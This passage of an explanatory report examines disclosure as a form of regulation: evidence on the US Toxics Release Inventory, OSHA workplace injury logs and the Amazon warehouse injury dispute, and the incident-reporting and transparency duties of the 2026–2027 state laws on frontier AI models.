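Two later studies examined what the companies did next. Konar and Cohen (1997) looked at the 40 companies with the largest share price falls and found that they later cut their reported releases more than others in their industries. Khanna, Quimio and Bojilova (1998) studied chemical companies over several years. Investors reacted little to the first figures but significantly to later ones, once they could compare a company's figures with its earlier ones. Companies that lost value released less at their own sites but sent more waste to other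 sites, so their total waste hardly changed.

Bui found a flaw in the statistics behind the share price results. The usual calculation treats each company's abnormal return as a separate piece of evidence. But the EPA publishes every company's figures on the same day, so any other news that affects polluting industries that day moves many of the shares together. If the average correlation between their abnormal returns is ρ, the true standard error is larger than the calculated one by a factor of:

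√[1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

With 436 companies, a correlation of only 0.02 makes the standard error about three times as large. A result that looked very unlikely to be chance could then easily have arisen by chance. Bui corrected for this in a sample of about 106 petroleum companies and found no significant reaction to the TRI. Their shares moved much like those of petroleum companies that had nothing to report.

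This doesn't refute Hamilton's result, because investors may have learned little about oil companies, which they already thought of as dirty, and more about other manufacturers. But his result is weaker evidence than a sample of 436 companies would usually provide, because he observed them all over the same few days of trading.

House prices are a more direct test of whether neighbours use the data. Bui and Mayer compared repeat sales of homes in Massachusetts and found that reported releases had no significant effect on prices in a zip code. But Moulton, Sanders and Wentland (2018) used data on millions of sales from the property website Zillow and found that when power plants and several other industries joined the inventory in 2000, the prices of homes near the newly listed plants fell immediately.

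Both results could be correct. Currie, Davis and colleagues (2015) studied 1,600 openings and closings of plants that release toxic chemicals, and found that an opening lowered home values by about 11 percent within half a mile and had little effect beyond that. A zip code can contain thousands of homes, most of them far from the plant, so the average value across the zip code could barely change. But their study measured the effect of having a plant nearby, while Moulton and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of learning what it releases.

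### How much disclosure reduced pollution

Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994, and the EPA called the programme one of the country's most cost-effective tools for protecting health. Some companies seem to have reacted to the law itself. In June 1988, a year before the EPA published any figures, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992. Its managers had seen the company's totals and knew they would soon be public.

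Nobody collected comparable figures before 1987, so researchers can't compare the trend in toxic releases before disclosure with the trend after it. Other rules also changed. In 1990, Congress told the EPA to regulate 189 hazardous air pollutants, many of them on the TRI list. Manufacturers also had to phase out 1,1,1-trichloroethane, a common degreasing solvent and a major TRI chemical, by 1996 because it damages the ozone layer, so releases of it would have fallen without any public database.

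The list of chemicals also changed, from about 300 at the start to more than 600 by 1995. Adding chemicals raises the reported total even if pollution stays the same, so a fair comparison must include only chemicals that were listed throughout. Even then, a factory can appear cleaner by switching to an unlisted chemical. A few sites can also strongly affect the national figures. Kraft, Abel and Stephan, in EPA's workshop proceedings, cite an estimate that 50 of the roughly 21,000 reporting facilities accounted for 31 percent of all releases in 1999.

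#### Plants that stopped reporting

Another problem is that reporting thresholds can exaggerate declines in releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year, it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,800. Because its use is now below the 10,000-pound threshold, its reported releases fall from 3,000 pounds to zero, though its real releases fell by only 7 percent.

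Data from Massachusetts sometimes show why a plant stopped reporting a chemical, which the federal data don't. Under the state's chemical-use law, plants also report how much of each chemical they use, and the form has an optional question about why a plant no longer reports a chemical. About a third of the plants it applies to answer it. Snyder used these answers, and each plant's earlier distance from the reporting threshold, to predict which of the plants that didn't answer had merely dropped below the threshold.

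She then estimated the missing releases in three ways. The lowest estimate treats them as zero, as most TRI users do without thinking about it. The middle one continues the plant's earlier trend, and the highest assumes that the plant kept releasing the last amount it reported. *What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008), the version Snyder published after changing her name, finds that up to 40 percent of the reported decline in Massachusetts may come from plants that stopped reporting because of the thresholds.

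This is a worst case, because a plant that uses less of a chemical will probably release less of it too. If the same share applied to the whole country, a reported fall of 45 percent would still mean a real fall of 27 percent. The national share could be higher or lower. For most Massachusetts plants, the state threshold is 10,000 pounds for every kind of use, so a plant that processes chemicals can drop out of the federal data while still using much more than the state threshold.

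The effect on rankings is worse. When Bennear sorted plants into four groups by their releases, up to 45 percent of them could be in the wrong group. A resident who looks up whether a plant is among the dirtiest quarter in the state may therefore get the wrong answer even if every company followed the rules.

#### Refineries and smog rules

Bui tested the other main explanation, that ordinary regulation caused the fall in reported releases. Petroleum refineries are a good industry for this test because crude oil makes up more than 90 percent of their inputs, so they can't easily switch to unlisted chemicals. From 1988 to 1995, their reported toxic air releases fell by about 40 percent, while total output rose. Between 1987 and 1992, they used more of three major groups of toxic chemicals but reported releasing less of them. Their toxic water releases rose by more than half, but this increase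 was less than 3 million pounds, while air releases fell by about 42 million pounds.

So the refineries probably did become cleaner, but their toxic air releases moved closely with ordinary air pollutants, such as the volatile organic compounds that help form smog. Toxic releases were lower at refineries that spent more on controlling ordinary pollution, and they also responded to stricter rules in counties that had failed federal air quality standards. Benzene and toluene are both TRI chemicals and volatile organic compounds, so a refinery that seals a leaking valve to meet a smog rule releases less of them. In the TRI data, that reduction then looks like an effect of disclosure.

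Bui thinks disclosure contributed mainly through state governments. Refineries released less per barrel of capacity in states that had used the TRI to set numerical targets for reducing toxic chemicals. This evidence is only suggestive, because Bui classified the states by the rules they had in 1999, after the period she studied, and some may have adopted their targets after their refineries had already improved. A larger study, summarised by EPA, supports the general point. Among about 31,000 manufacturing plants, releases fell more in states that required plants to plan how to prevent pollution.

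Kraft and colleagues also found that plants that cut their releases outnumbered plants that increased them by a wider margin in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. This could mean that local campaigners used the data effectively, or that states with many conservationists pass stricter laws. A comparison of 40 states can't show which explanation is right.

#### The chemicals added in 1995

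The EPA added 243 chemicals to the inventory in 1995, giving researchers a second chance to observe how companies respond to disclosure. In *How Firms Respond to Mandatory Information Disclosure*, Doshi, Dowell and Toffel (2011) followed the new chemicals at 38,086 plants until 2000. Reported amounts rose in every group they compared, although they describe some plants as improving more than others. Amounts rose by roughly 7 percent a year at plants in the same city as their headquarters and 12 percent at other plants. They rose by about 7 percent a year at privately held companies and 13 percent at publicly traded ones.

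Pollution probably wasn't rising as fast as these increases suggest. The average is so low that most plants must have reported none of the new chemicals in most years, so part of the increase may come from plants that started to report them. The study also has no comparison group of plants that did not have to disclose, so it can't show how much disclosure reduced releases.

Companies with publicly traded shares did worse than those without, which is the opposite of what we would expect if fear of a falling share price made companies clean up. Doshi and colleagues suggest that private owners can more easily fund improvements that take years to pay off, and that executives care more about their reputation in the city where they live. Both explanations are plausible, and neither depends on investors reading the TRI.

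### Checking the reports against the air

All these studies rely on what companies say they released. In 2006, Hamilton and Scott de Marchi compared companies' reported air releases with readings from the EPA's air monitors. If a chemical's reported releases fall steeply, its concentration in the air nearby should fall too. They found that large reported drops did not always come with similar drops in the monitor readings.

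A mismatch doesn't prove that a company misreported. Monitors also pick up exhaust from cars and releases from plants too small to report, and a change in the wind can matter more than a change at the factory. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a test that looks only at the first digit of each number. In many sets of figures that span several orders of magnitude, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d follows Benford's law:

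share = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

About 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. A plant's releases have to double to go from 1,000 to 2,000 pounds, but need to grow by only 11 percent to go from 9,000 to 10,000, so they are likely to spend longer in the first range. People who make up numbers tend to use the digits too evenly.

The monitor readings followed this pattern, so de Marchi and Hamilton expected accurate company reports to follow it too. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not, and they concluded that plants were not reporting their releases of these two chemicals accurately. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it doesn't show that the plants were dishonest. Rounding also changes first digits, and the TRI form has long allowed plants to give a range instead of a number for many releases below 1,000 pounds. An inspector can use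 the test to decide which chemicals to look at first, but not to identify a plant that cheated.

Outsiders can now also take their own measurements. In August 2026, the Environmental Integrity Project (2026), an advocacy group, sampled the air at three homes in Port Neches and Groves, Texas, for ethylene oxide, a gas that causes cancer. The five-day averages were 172, 75 and 50 parts per trillion. The EPA's upper limit for acceptable lifetime cancer risk, 1 in 10,000, corresponds to 11 parts per trillion, so the averages were between 4 and 16 times that concentration. At one of the homes, researchers from Johns Hopkins University and the company Aerodyne ran three other instruments and got similar results.

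The measurements are convincing for those five days, but lifetime risk depends on the average over decades. Five days of readings also can't show whether any plant underreported, because a TRI report gives only a total for the year. The choice of limit matters even more. Texas's environmental agency considers ethylene oxide far less potent than the EPA does, and the levels at all three homes are well below its 2020 guideline for long-term exposure, 2,400 parts per trillion.

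### Why pounds mislead

The same disagreement affects every attempt to rank polluters, because a pound of one chemical can be thousands of times as harmful as a pound of another. Where a plant releases a chemical also matters. Metal mines report more pounds than any other industry, but most of this is waste they leave on land, often in remote places. A small factory in a city may put far more people at risk.

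The EPA's Risk-Screening Environmental Indicators (RSEI) model tries to account for this. It estimates how each release spreads through air or water, and then calculates a score:

score = toxicity weight × estimated dose × number of people exposed

Here are two hypothetical plants whose releases spread in the same way:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Pounds released to air | 100,000 | 500 |
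| Toxicity weight per pound | 1 | 1,000 |
| People exposed | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Pounds × toxicity | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Pounds × toxicity × people | 200 million | 25 billion |

Plant A releases 200 times as many pounds as Plant B, but Plant B's final score is 125 times as high. A newspaper that ranked the plants by pounds would investigate the wrong one.

The scores have no units and don't predict a number of cancer cases. Their accuracy depends on the companies' estimates and the toxicity weights. In 2016, for example, the EPA concluded that ethylene oxide was about 30 times as likely to cause cancer in adults as it had previously thought. Plants that sterilise medical equipment with the gas became much more prominent in risk rankings, though their emissions had not risen. A low score doesn't always mean low risk, because the model doesn't estimate exposure from most waste left on land.

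Journalists have used the model to make maps that few readers could have made from the raw reports. In 2008, USA Today used it to rank the air outside about 128,000 schools and found 435 where the air appeared worse than at an Ohio school that had closed because of pollution from a nearby plant. The EPA responded by monitoring the air at more than 60 schools. At most of them it found levels below those it considered a concern, though manganese was high at a school in East Liverpool, Ohio. The newspaper's ranking was a proper use of the model, which is meant to help people decide where to measure.

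ProPublica made a more detailed map in 2021 from five years of data and identified more than 1,000 hot spots. It estimated that about 256,000 people lived with a cancer risk from industrial air pollution above the EPA's limit of 1 in 10,000. Individual plants had passed the EPA's checks, but the agency had seldom added up the risks from neighbouring plants. Before publication, reporters asked companies to check their figures. Some replied that they had submitted wrong numbers to the government, and only then corrected errors that had been public for years.

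### Raw data against analysis

Some states only passed on the TRI data for plants within their borders, while others processed the data into reports and analysis that residents could understand without being experts. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008) estimated each policy's effect on the total pounds released and on the risk to people's health.

| State policy | Pounds released | Health risk |
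|---|---|---|
| Passing on raw data | Fell | Little effect |
| Processing data into analysis | Not the main effect reported | Fell significantly |

Companies can easily reduce pounds without reducing risk, which explains what may seem like a contradiction in the top row. Suppose a plant releases 100,000 pounds of a mild solvent and 100 pounds of a chemical that is 10,000 times as toxic per pound. If a new process halves the solvent releases, the plant's total pounds fall by about half, but its toxicity-weighted total falls by less than 5 percent. If the new process also releases an extra 50 pounds of the more toxic chemical, the plant still reports about half as many pounds, but its toxicity-weighted total rises by 41 percent.

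A manager who expects the local paper to list the biggest polluters by weight has every reason to cut total pounds, even if the risk doesn't fall. Bae and colleagues found that simply passing on the data was counterproductive in some instances. When the state publishes an analysis of risk, the manager gets more credit for cutting small releases that pose a high risk.

This is some of the best evidence on how to publish safety data, because it compares two forms of the same information rather than disclosure with secrecy. However, states did not choose their policies at random. A state that pays staff to analyse pollution data may also inspect plants more often or have stricter rules, and either could reduce health risks. Bui's refineries show how easily the effects of regulation can be mistaken for those of disclosure. But a generally stricter state should probably reduce both pounds and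 risk, so strictness alone doesn't easily explain why the two policies had different effects.

The finding also fits the theory of targeted transparency, but it doesn't justify withholding the raw data. ProPublica and USA Today needed records for individual plants to make their maps, and outsiders need the same records to check a state's analysis.

### The inventory in 2026

EPA still runs the programme, and its *Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program* page, updated on September 10, 2026, offers the data, the agency's annual analysis and the RSEI model. The list of chemicals is still growing, mainly because a 2019 law automatically adds certain PFAS, long-lasting industrial compounds sometimes called "forever chemicals". The reports due on July 1, 2026 covered nine more, which brought the number of PFAS on the list to 205, according to Urban Milwaukee's *EPA Adds Nine Additional PFAS to the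 Toxics Release Inventory*. E&E News noted that plants reported only 522 of the 827 chemicals on the list for 2022.

According to EPA, 21,669 facilities reported releasing 3.3 billion pounds of toxic chemicals in 2023, 21 percent less than ten years earlier. EPA also noted in a 2025 press release that releases fell by 54 percent between 1998 and 2023 while the economy grew by 74 percent. These figures don't show how much of the decline was caused by disclosure.

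Recent trends are less clear because reports imply different totals for 2021. Borst (2025) reported in *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* that releases rose by about 10 percent from 2021 to 2023, from 3.05 billion pounds to 3.35 billion. E&E News had earlier reported, from the EPA's previous analysis, that releases in 2022 were only 1 percent higher than in 2021. That would put the 2021 total at about 3.25 billion pounds and the two-year rise at about 3 percent. The EPA says releases have changed little in the past few years.

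The EPA now publishes the raw data well before its analysis. It released preliminary data for 2024 on August 5, 2025 (EPA, 2025). Its analysis of the 2023 data came out about two weeks later, nearly 20 months after that year ended. Someone who can use the raw files can start more than a year before a resident who waits for the analysis.

The TRI is better protected than the EPA's greenhouse gas reporting programme because the 1986 law itself requires plants to report and the EPA to publish. The Trump administration put the greenhouse gas programme on hold, and outsiders got the 2024 figures only through a freedom of information request, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program*.

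That law doesn't require the EPA to tell people how dangerous the pollution is. *The EPA's data on cancer risk from air pollution has gone dark* (Mulkey, August 2026) reported that the agency had left cancer risk estimates out of the latest update to its national air pollution data, which is separate from the TRI. The agency still publishes the raw pollution figures. Darya Minovi of the Union of Concerned Scientists had used the estimates for a 2023 map of plants that emit ethylene oxide. The map highlighted 23 sterilisation plants that the EPA had linked to elevated cancer risk, and campaigners used it to push for stricter limits.

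Minovi had turned to the estimates because people living near the plants kept asking how much the emissions raised their cancer risk. An RSEI score can show them how their plant compares with others, but answering their question requires converting the data into cancer risks, as ProPublica did.

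## Workplace injury logs

American employers report the hours worked and the number of people hurt at each site. An outsider can therefore calculate an injury rate from one public file. NHTSA's crash reports don't allow a similar calculation because they contain no mileage. The best-known result is a long dispute over whether Amazon's warehouses are more dangerous than other companies'. The two sides agree on most of the numbers but disagree about what to compare them with.

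### What employers file

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, requires employers to keep a log with one line per injury, a longer report on each incident and an annual summary. An injury or illness is "recordable" if it leads to death, loss of consciousness, days off work, lighter duties or medical treatment beyond first aid.

Sites with at least 250 employees must send OSHA their summaries, as must sites with at least 20 in certain industries, according to AIHA, an association of workplace health specialists (2025). Since 2024, many sites with 100 or more employees in hazardous industries have also had to send details of each case. For 2024, OSHA published about 370,000 summaries and partial data from more than 732,000 case records (*US Department of Labor releases 2024 injury, illness data*). OSHA's *ITA Case Detail Data Dictionary*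 (2026) lists fields for the time the person started work and the time of the incident, so a researcher can check whether injuries cluster at the end of long shifts.

The standard injury rate is:

injuries per 100 full-time workers = cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 is the number of hours that 100 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Suppose a warehouse has 1,200 employees, many of them part-time, who together work 1.8 million hours and have 54 recordable injuries:

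54 × 200,000 / 1,800,000 = 6.0

Dividing by the number of employees instead of hours worked would give 4.5 per 100 and make the warehouse look safer only because its staff work short weeks. The rate is also subject to chance. With 54 cases, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 7.8, so ranking individual warehouses is much less reliable than comparing whole companies.

### The fight over publishing the logs

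In 2016, OSHA adopted a rule to collect injury records electronically and put them online. Business groups objected that people would misread the figures without context. In 2019, before OSHA had begun to collect records of individual cases, the first Trump administration dropped that part of the rule, arguing that publication could expose injured workers' private information. Public Citizen sued, but a federal court upheld the change in 2021.

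The Department of Labor, which includes OSHA, also refused to release the yearly summaries, arguing that they contained confidential business information. This argument was weak because employers already had to post the summaries at work, where any employee could read them. Public Citizen and the nonprofit newsroom Reveal sued separately, and both won in 2020. OSHA then put the summaries online.

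Reveal had already obtained records through employees, who have a right to see their own site's log. In 2019 it published an analysis of internal records from 23 of Amazon's 110 fulfilment centres, which had 9.6 serious injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2018, against an industry average of 4. These centres may not have been typical, since people at dangerous sites have more reason to help a reporter. Others could later use the public summaries to check injury rates across the whole company.

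The Biden administration restored case-level reporting in 2023, and OSHA dealt with the privacy objection by not collecting workers' names. The second Trump administration has kept publishing the data, and OSHA's *Injury Tracking Application (ITA) Data* now covers injuries from 2025. Employers still dispute the details of the reporting rules. In December 2026, Occupational Health & Safety's *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online* reported that in Michigan, a paper summary doesn't satisfy the duty to file online.

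### Amazon and other warehouses

The Strategic Organizing Center (SOC), a coalition of labour unions, compares Amazon's injury rates with those of other warehouses every year. In 2021, it gave the data to the Washington Post, whose own analysis reached similar conclusions (Greene and Alcantara, *Amazon warehouse workers suffer serious injuries at higher rates than other firms*). The SOC's *Failure to Deliver* (2025) reports 6.2 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers at Amazon's warehouses in 2024, 66 percent higher than the 3.7 at other warehouses. The rate of serious injuries was 5.9 at Amazon and 3.0 elsewhere. Amazon employed 39 percent of American warehouse workers and had 56 percent of the serious injuries.

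"Serious" injuries are those that led to days off work or to lighter duties. Amazon's rate of injuries with days off was 1.0, lower than the rate at other warehouses, which was somewhere between 1.3 and 1.6. Amazon's higher rate of serious injuries therefore comes entirely from injuries that led to lighter duties, where its rate of 4.9 was at least three times theirs.

Amazon's mix of injuries has also changed. These are the SOC's figures for all of the company's warehouse and delivery sites:

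| Injuries per 100 full-time workers | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Days off work | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Light duty | 3.3 | 4.5 |
| Other recordable injuries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Amazon often cites its rate of injuries with days off, which it says fell by 75 percent from 2019 to 2023. But in the table, a rise in injuries that led to light duty offsets most of the fall since 2020. This shift may be legitimate, because a worker with a sore back may be better off with easier tasks than at home. Because of the shift, though, the total is a better measure of safety than either category alone.

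Amazon has long answered such comparisons by saying it records injuries unusually thoroughly. A company that recorded every minor injury should have many in the mildest category, which covers injuries that need medical treatment but no time off or change of duties. Amazon's rate in that category was about 0.3 in 2024, less than half that of other warehouses. However, if Amazon's managers give people light duty for injuries that other companies would ignore, some mild injuries would count as serious. So the 66 percent gap in all injuries is more reliable than the claim that serious injuries are twice as common.

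The case-level records show how injuries vary within a year, which yearly totals cannot. Amazon's sites had 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, about a third more than the week before, and 1,043 in the week of Cyber Monday, the highest weekly total of the year. Amazon brings in extra staff and requires overtime for its big sales, so some of the increase must come from people working more hours. Employers report hours only for the whole year, so weekly injury rates can't be calculated from the data.

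Internal documents helped fill this gap. The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024) followed an 18-month inquiry under Senator Bernie Sanders, in which staff interviewed 135 workers. The committee's interim report had drawn on Amazon's weekly injury rates, which were highest in these peak weeks. Because the rates account for hours worked, longer hours alone do not explain the increase.

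The committee also described Project Soteria, an internal study that linked injuries to the pace of work and recommended changes that Amazon's leaders rejected. Amazon replies that its economists found the study flawed, and that its injury rates fell while its deliveries got faster. It also cites a judge in Washington state who heard six weeks of testimony and ruled that the state had not shown the pace of work to be hazardous. The public injury records can't settle this dispute, because they don't show how fast people were working.

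### Choosing a comparison

Amazon's reported progress depends on the starting year. Its warehouses had 6.54 recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers in 2023, according to the Senate committee. That was 27 percent lower than in 2019, the baseline Amazon prefers, but only about 10 percent lower than in 2017. The SOC starts from 2020, and the rate barely fell between then and 2023. 2020 is a natural baseline because it was the last full year before Amazon promised to halve its injury rate by 2025. However, Amazon had also relaxed its production targets during the pandemic, and injuries had fallen sharply.

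Amazon says that its recordable rate in US warehousing fell by another 16 percent in 2025. If the SOC's figure of 6.2 fell by the same percentage, it would be about 5.2, which would be progress but still well above the 3.7 at other warehouses in 2024.

The bigger dispute is over which warehouses to use as a benchmark. Amazon uses the government's average for warehouses with at least 1,000 employees, which was 5.4 in 2023, compared with 4.8 for warehouses of all sizes. It argues that this is fair because its buildings in the comparison average 1,400 employees. The committee objected that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses were that large. It also pointed out that those 168 employed nearly 80 percent of all workers in warehouses of that size, which means the average largely reflected Amazon's own warehouses.

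A simple example shows how much this can hide. If one company employs 80 percent of the workers in a category and has 6 injuries per 100, while everyone else has 3, the category's average is:

0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.4

The company is twice as dangerous as its competitors but only 11 percent worse than the average. Taking Amazon out of the benchmark, as the committee and the SOC both did, solves this problem, but it doesn't answer Amazon's point that large warehouses may be more dangerous whoever runs them. A fairer test would compare Amazon's 168 large warehouses with the 87 that other companies run, which anyone can do with the public file.

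Amazon does better in the courier category, where its injury rate in 2023 was 6.3, against an industry average of 9.7. But in its 2021 data, Amazon moved 393 sites from the warehouse category to the courier category, and the SOC saw no change in the work done there. Amazon also relies on independent contractors to deliver packages, and their injuries don't appear in its figures. The industry average includes companies that employ their own drivers, so the two rates probably cover quite different jobs.

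An Amazon representative made a similar complaint to The Nation (2024), saying that competitors report injuries under "different reporting codes" and that this makes the industry average inaccurate. That could be true, because employers choose the code for each site. Researchers should therefore check what a site does before they rely on its code.

### Injuries missing from the file

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2023), an audit of how OSHA handles warehouse injuries, found that from 2016 to 2020 an average of 59 percent of establishments across all industries failed to submit their required yearly reports. Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) notes that OSHA couldn't tell whether a given establishment had to report, so it couldn't remind the right employers or effectively penalise them.

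If the most dangerous warehouses were the ones that didn't file, other companies would look too safe compared with Amazon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates injury rates from its own survey of employers, which allows a rough check. Averaging the 2023 rates for Amazon and other warehouses, weighted by Amazon's 39 percent share of the workforce in 2024, gives an industry rate of about 4.8. The bureau's survey also gave 4.8, so missing reports don't seem to distort the comparison much.

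But the survey also relies on employers' logs, so this check can't detect injuries that employers never wrote down. OSHA's recording rules give employers a reason to leave some injuries out. The agency lists 14 treatments that count as first aid, including ice and non-prescription painkillers. If a worker with a strained shoulder gets ice at the warehouse and goes back to her normal job, the employer doesn't have to record the injury, but it would have to if a doctor prescribed a stronger painkiller.

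The Senate committee found evidence that this affected Amazon's records. Safety staff described pressure to keep injured workers away from outside doctors. A 2022 training slide appeared to recommend limiting light duty to the day of the injury, because light duty on that day alone doesn't make an injury recordable. At a Texas warehouse, only 7 percent of 476 injuries in 2021 and 2022 were listed as recordable. OSHA also found that a New York warehouse had failed to record 11 injuries in a month and a half, all of which needed more than first aid.

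Amazon says that its on-site centres provide only first aid, that employees may see an outside doctor whenever they want, and that OSHA found only "small clerical errors". Eleven missing injuries at one site seem like more than a clerical problem, but they don't show how often this happens elsewhere. The 7 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because Amazon logs even small cuts. The committee asked for recent company-wide totals that included these minor injuries, but Amazon didn't provide them.

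If Amazon does leave out injuries, its true rate is even higher than the published one. The gap with other warehouses isn't necessarily wider, though, since they have the same incentive to underreport and far fewer people check their logs. OSHA can't easily investigate old records because, since 2017, it has been able to cite recordkeeping violations only from the previous six months.

### Press releases about violations

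OSHA's fines are small for a large company. The maximum for a serious violation was a little over $16,000 in 2024, and the proposed penalties for more than 50 violations at Amazon came to less than $300,000. Publicity may be a stronger threat. In 2009, OSHA began sending local newspapers and trade publications a press release whenever an inspection led to fines of at least $40,000.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), Johnson, an economist at Duke University, used this cutoff as a natural experiment. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but OSHA would issue a press release only about the first employer. Johnson compared what happened at other workplaces after fines just above and just below the cutoff. Any difference between the two groups probably comes from the publicity rather than the violations.

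After OSHA issued a press release about one facility, compliance at others nearby improved by 73 percent, according to the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy, and Johnson also found fewer injuries. He estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. His evidence suggests that employers worried about how their own workers would react. The American Economic Association notes that the effect may be weaker where unions and local newspapers have declined.

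Researchers can see violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, and Johnson's *Online Appendix* explains that a press release might change which workplaces those are. If a release encouraged workers at dangerous sites to complain, for example, inspectors would visit more of those sites and the improvement would look smaller than it was. The estimate also applies to fines near $40,000, and a newspaper would probably stop printing the releases if it received one every day.

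OSHA published its inspection results online, so the press releases mainly drew attention to facts people could already look up. Safety also improved at mines when their owners had to repeat public records in their financial reports, and health risks fell more in states that analysed their pollution data. Johnson's result is stronger evidence than the comparison of states, because the $40,000 cutoff made the choice of whom to publicise close to random.

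Even if OSHA's press releases about violations make workplaces safer, press releases about the warehouses with the highest injury rates might not. Inspectors decide whether a company has violated a rule, so a manager who fears publicity about violations has to fix the hazards before an inspector arrives. But companies record their own injuries, and a manager who fears publicity about injury rates could also treat more injuries with only first aid, such as ice packs, which keeps them out of the log.

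## What AI developers must disclose now

The US states that regulate advanced AI keep individual incident reports confidential and plan to publish anonymous totals once a year, whereas OSHA publishes individual injury cases and anyone can look up the employer. Outsiders can read other documents from AI developers, including safety policies and summaries of test results, but the developers decide much of what goes into them. Much of what the public learned about AI incidents in 2026 came from accounts that companies published voluntarily.

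California's law, SB 53, took effect in 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its rules on safety policies and audits don't apply until 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm thinks the three laws together already amount to a national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the Washington think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

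### Which models the state laws cover

All three laws apply to "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. The laws cover a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train and 5 × 10²⁵ to fine-tune, because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶. If its developer then finds a more efficient method and builds an equally capable model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, the laws don't cover the new model.

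*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, warns that more efficient training will soon produce models below the threshold that outperform the current best. This has already begun at Anthropic, whose chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If he counted operations as the laws require, Anthropic has no duty to report incidents involving most of its new models.

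Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as "large" and have extra duties. In New York and Illinois, smaller companies with frontier models have the same duty to report incidents as large developers, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers.

### What the public can read

The public documents describe a developer's plans and tests, while the confidential ones describe what went wrong or might go wrong inside the company.

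| Document | Who produces it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Anyone, with redactions |
| Transparency report on each new model | All frontier developers | Anyone, with redactions |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers, usually every three months | Government only |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Government only |
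| Annual incident summary | The state agency | Anyone, as anonymous totals |
| Compliance audit | An outside auditor, in Illinois from 2028 | Anyone, with redactions |

A safety framework explains how a developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what the developer will do about that risk. It must cover topics including outside testing, protection against theft and the risks of using a model inside the company before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California have identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports.

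The basic transparency report need only give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, the developer's website, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all of this in the "system card", the long technical document that many already publish with a new model.

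Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This improves on the federal crash files, where Tesla could withhold every narrative by making a general claim of confidentiality. The penalties also cover false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

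The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds two useful requirements. Large developers must publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so researchers shouldn't have to work from scanned forms like those California once published for self-driving cars. Developers must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must have no financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

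The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks and transparency reports, but not the section on reporting incidents. An auditor would check whether the developer has a procedure for identifying incidents and follows it, but the law doesn't require the auditor to search the developer's logs for incidents that should have been reported.

### What only governments receive

The states differ mainly in how quickly developers must report an incident and to whom. This table draws on the texts of the New York and Illinois laws (the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* is the amended New York version) and the copy of California's reporting rules on the legal database Counsel Stack. Reuters is the source for the California penalty.

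| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | Same as New York |
| First annual summary | Beginning January 1, 2027 | Beginning January 1, 2028 | By January 1, 2029 |
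| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Even the fines for repeated violations are small for companies of this size. Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete report to NHTSA, more than the maximum for a first violation under any of these laws.

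The deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred. Suppose an AI agent does something reportable on July 1 and the company notices on September 1. In California the company would have until September 16 to file, 77 days after the event. In New York it would have until September 4, 12 days earlier. In both states, most of the delay would come from the two months the company took to notice.

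The developer files a brief report on a state form, giving the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. Cruise's first report to NHTSA would have satisfied a rule like this if it had honestly described only what the company knew at the time.

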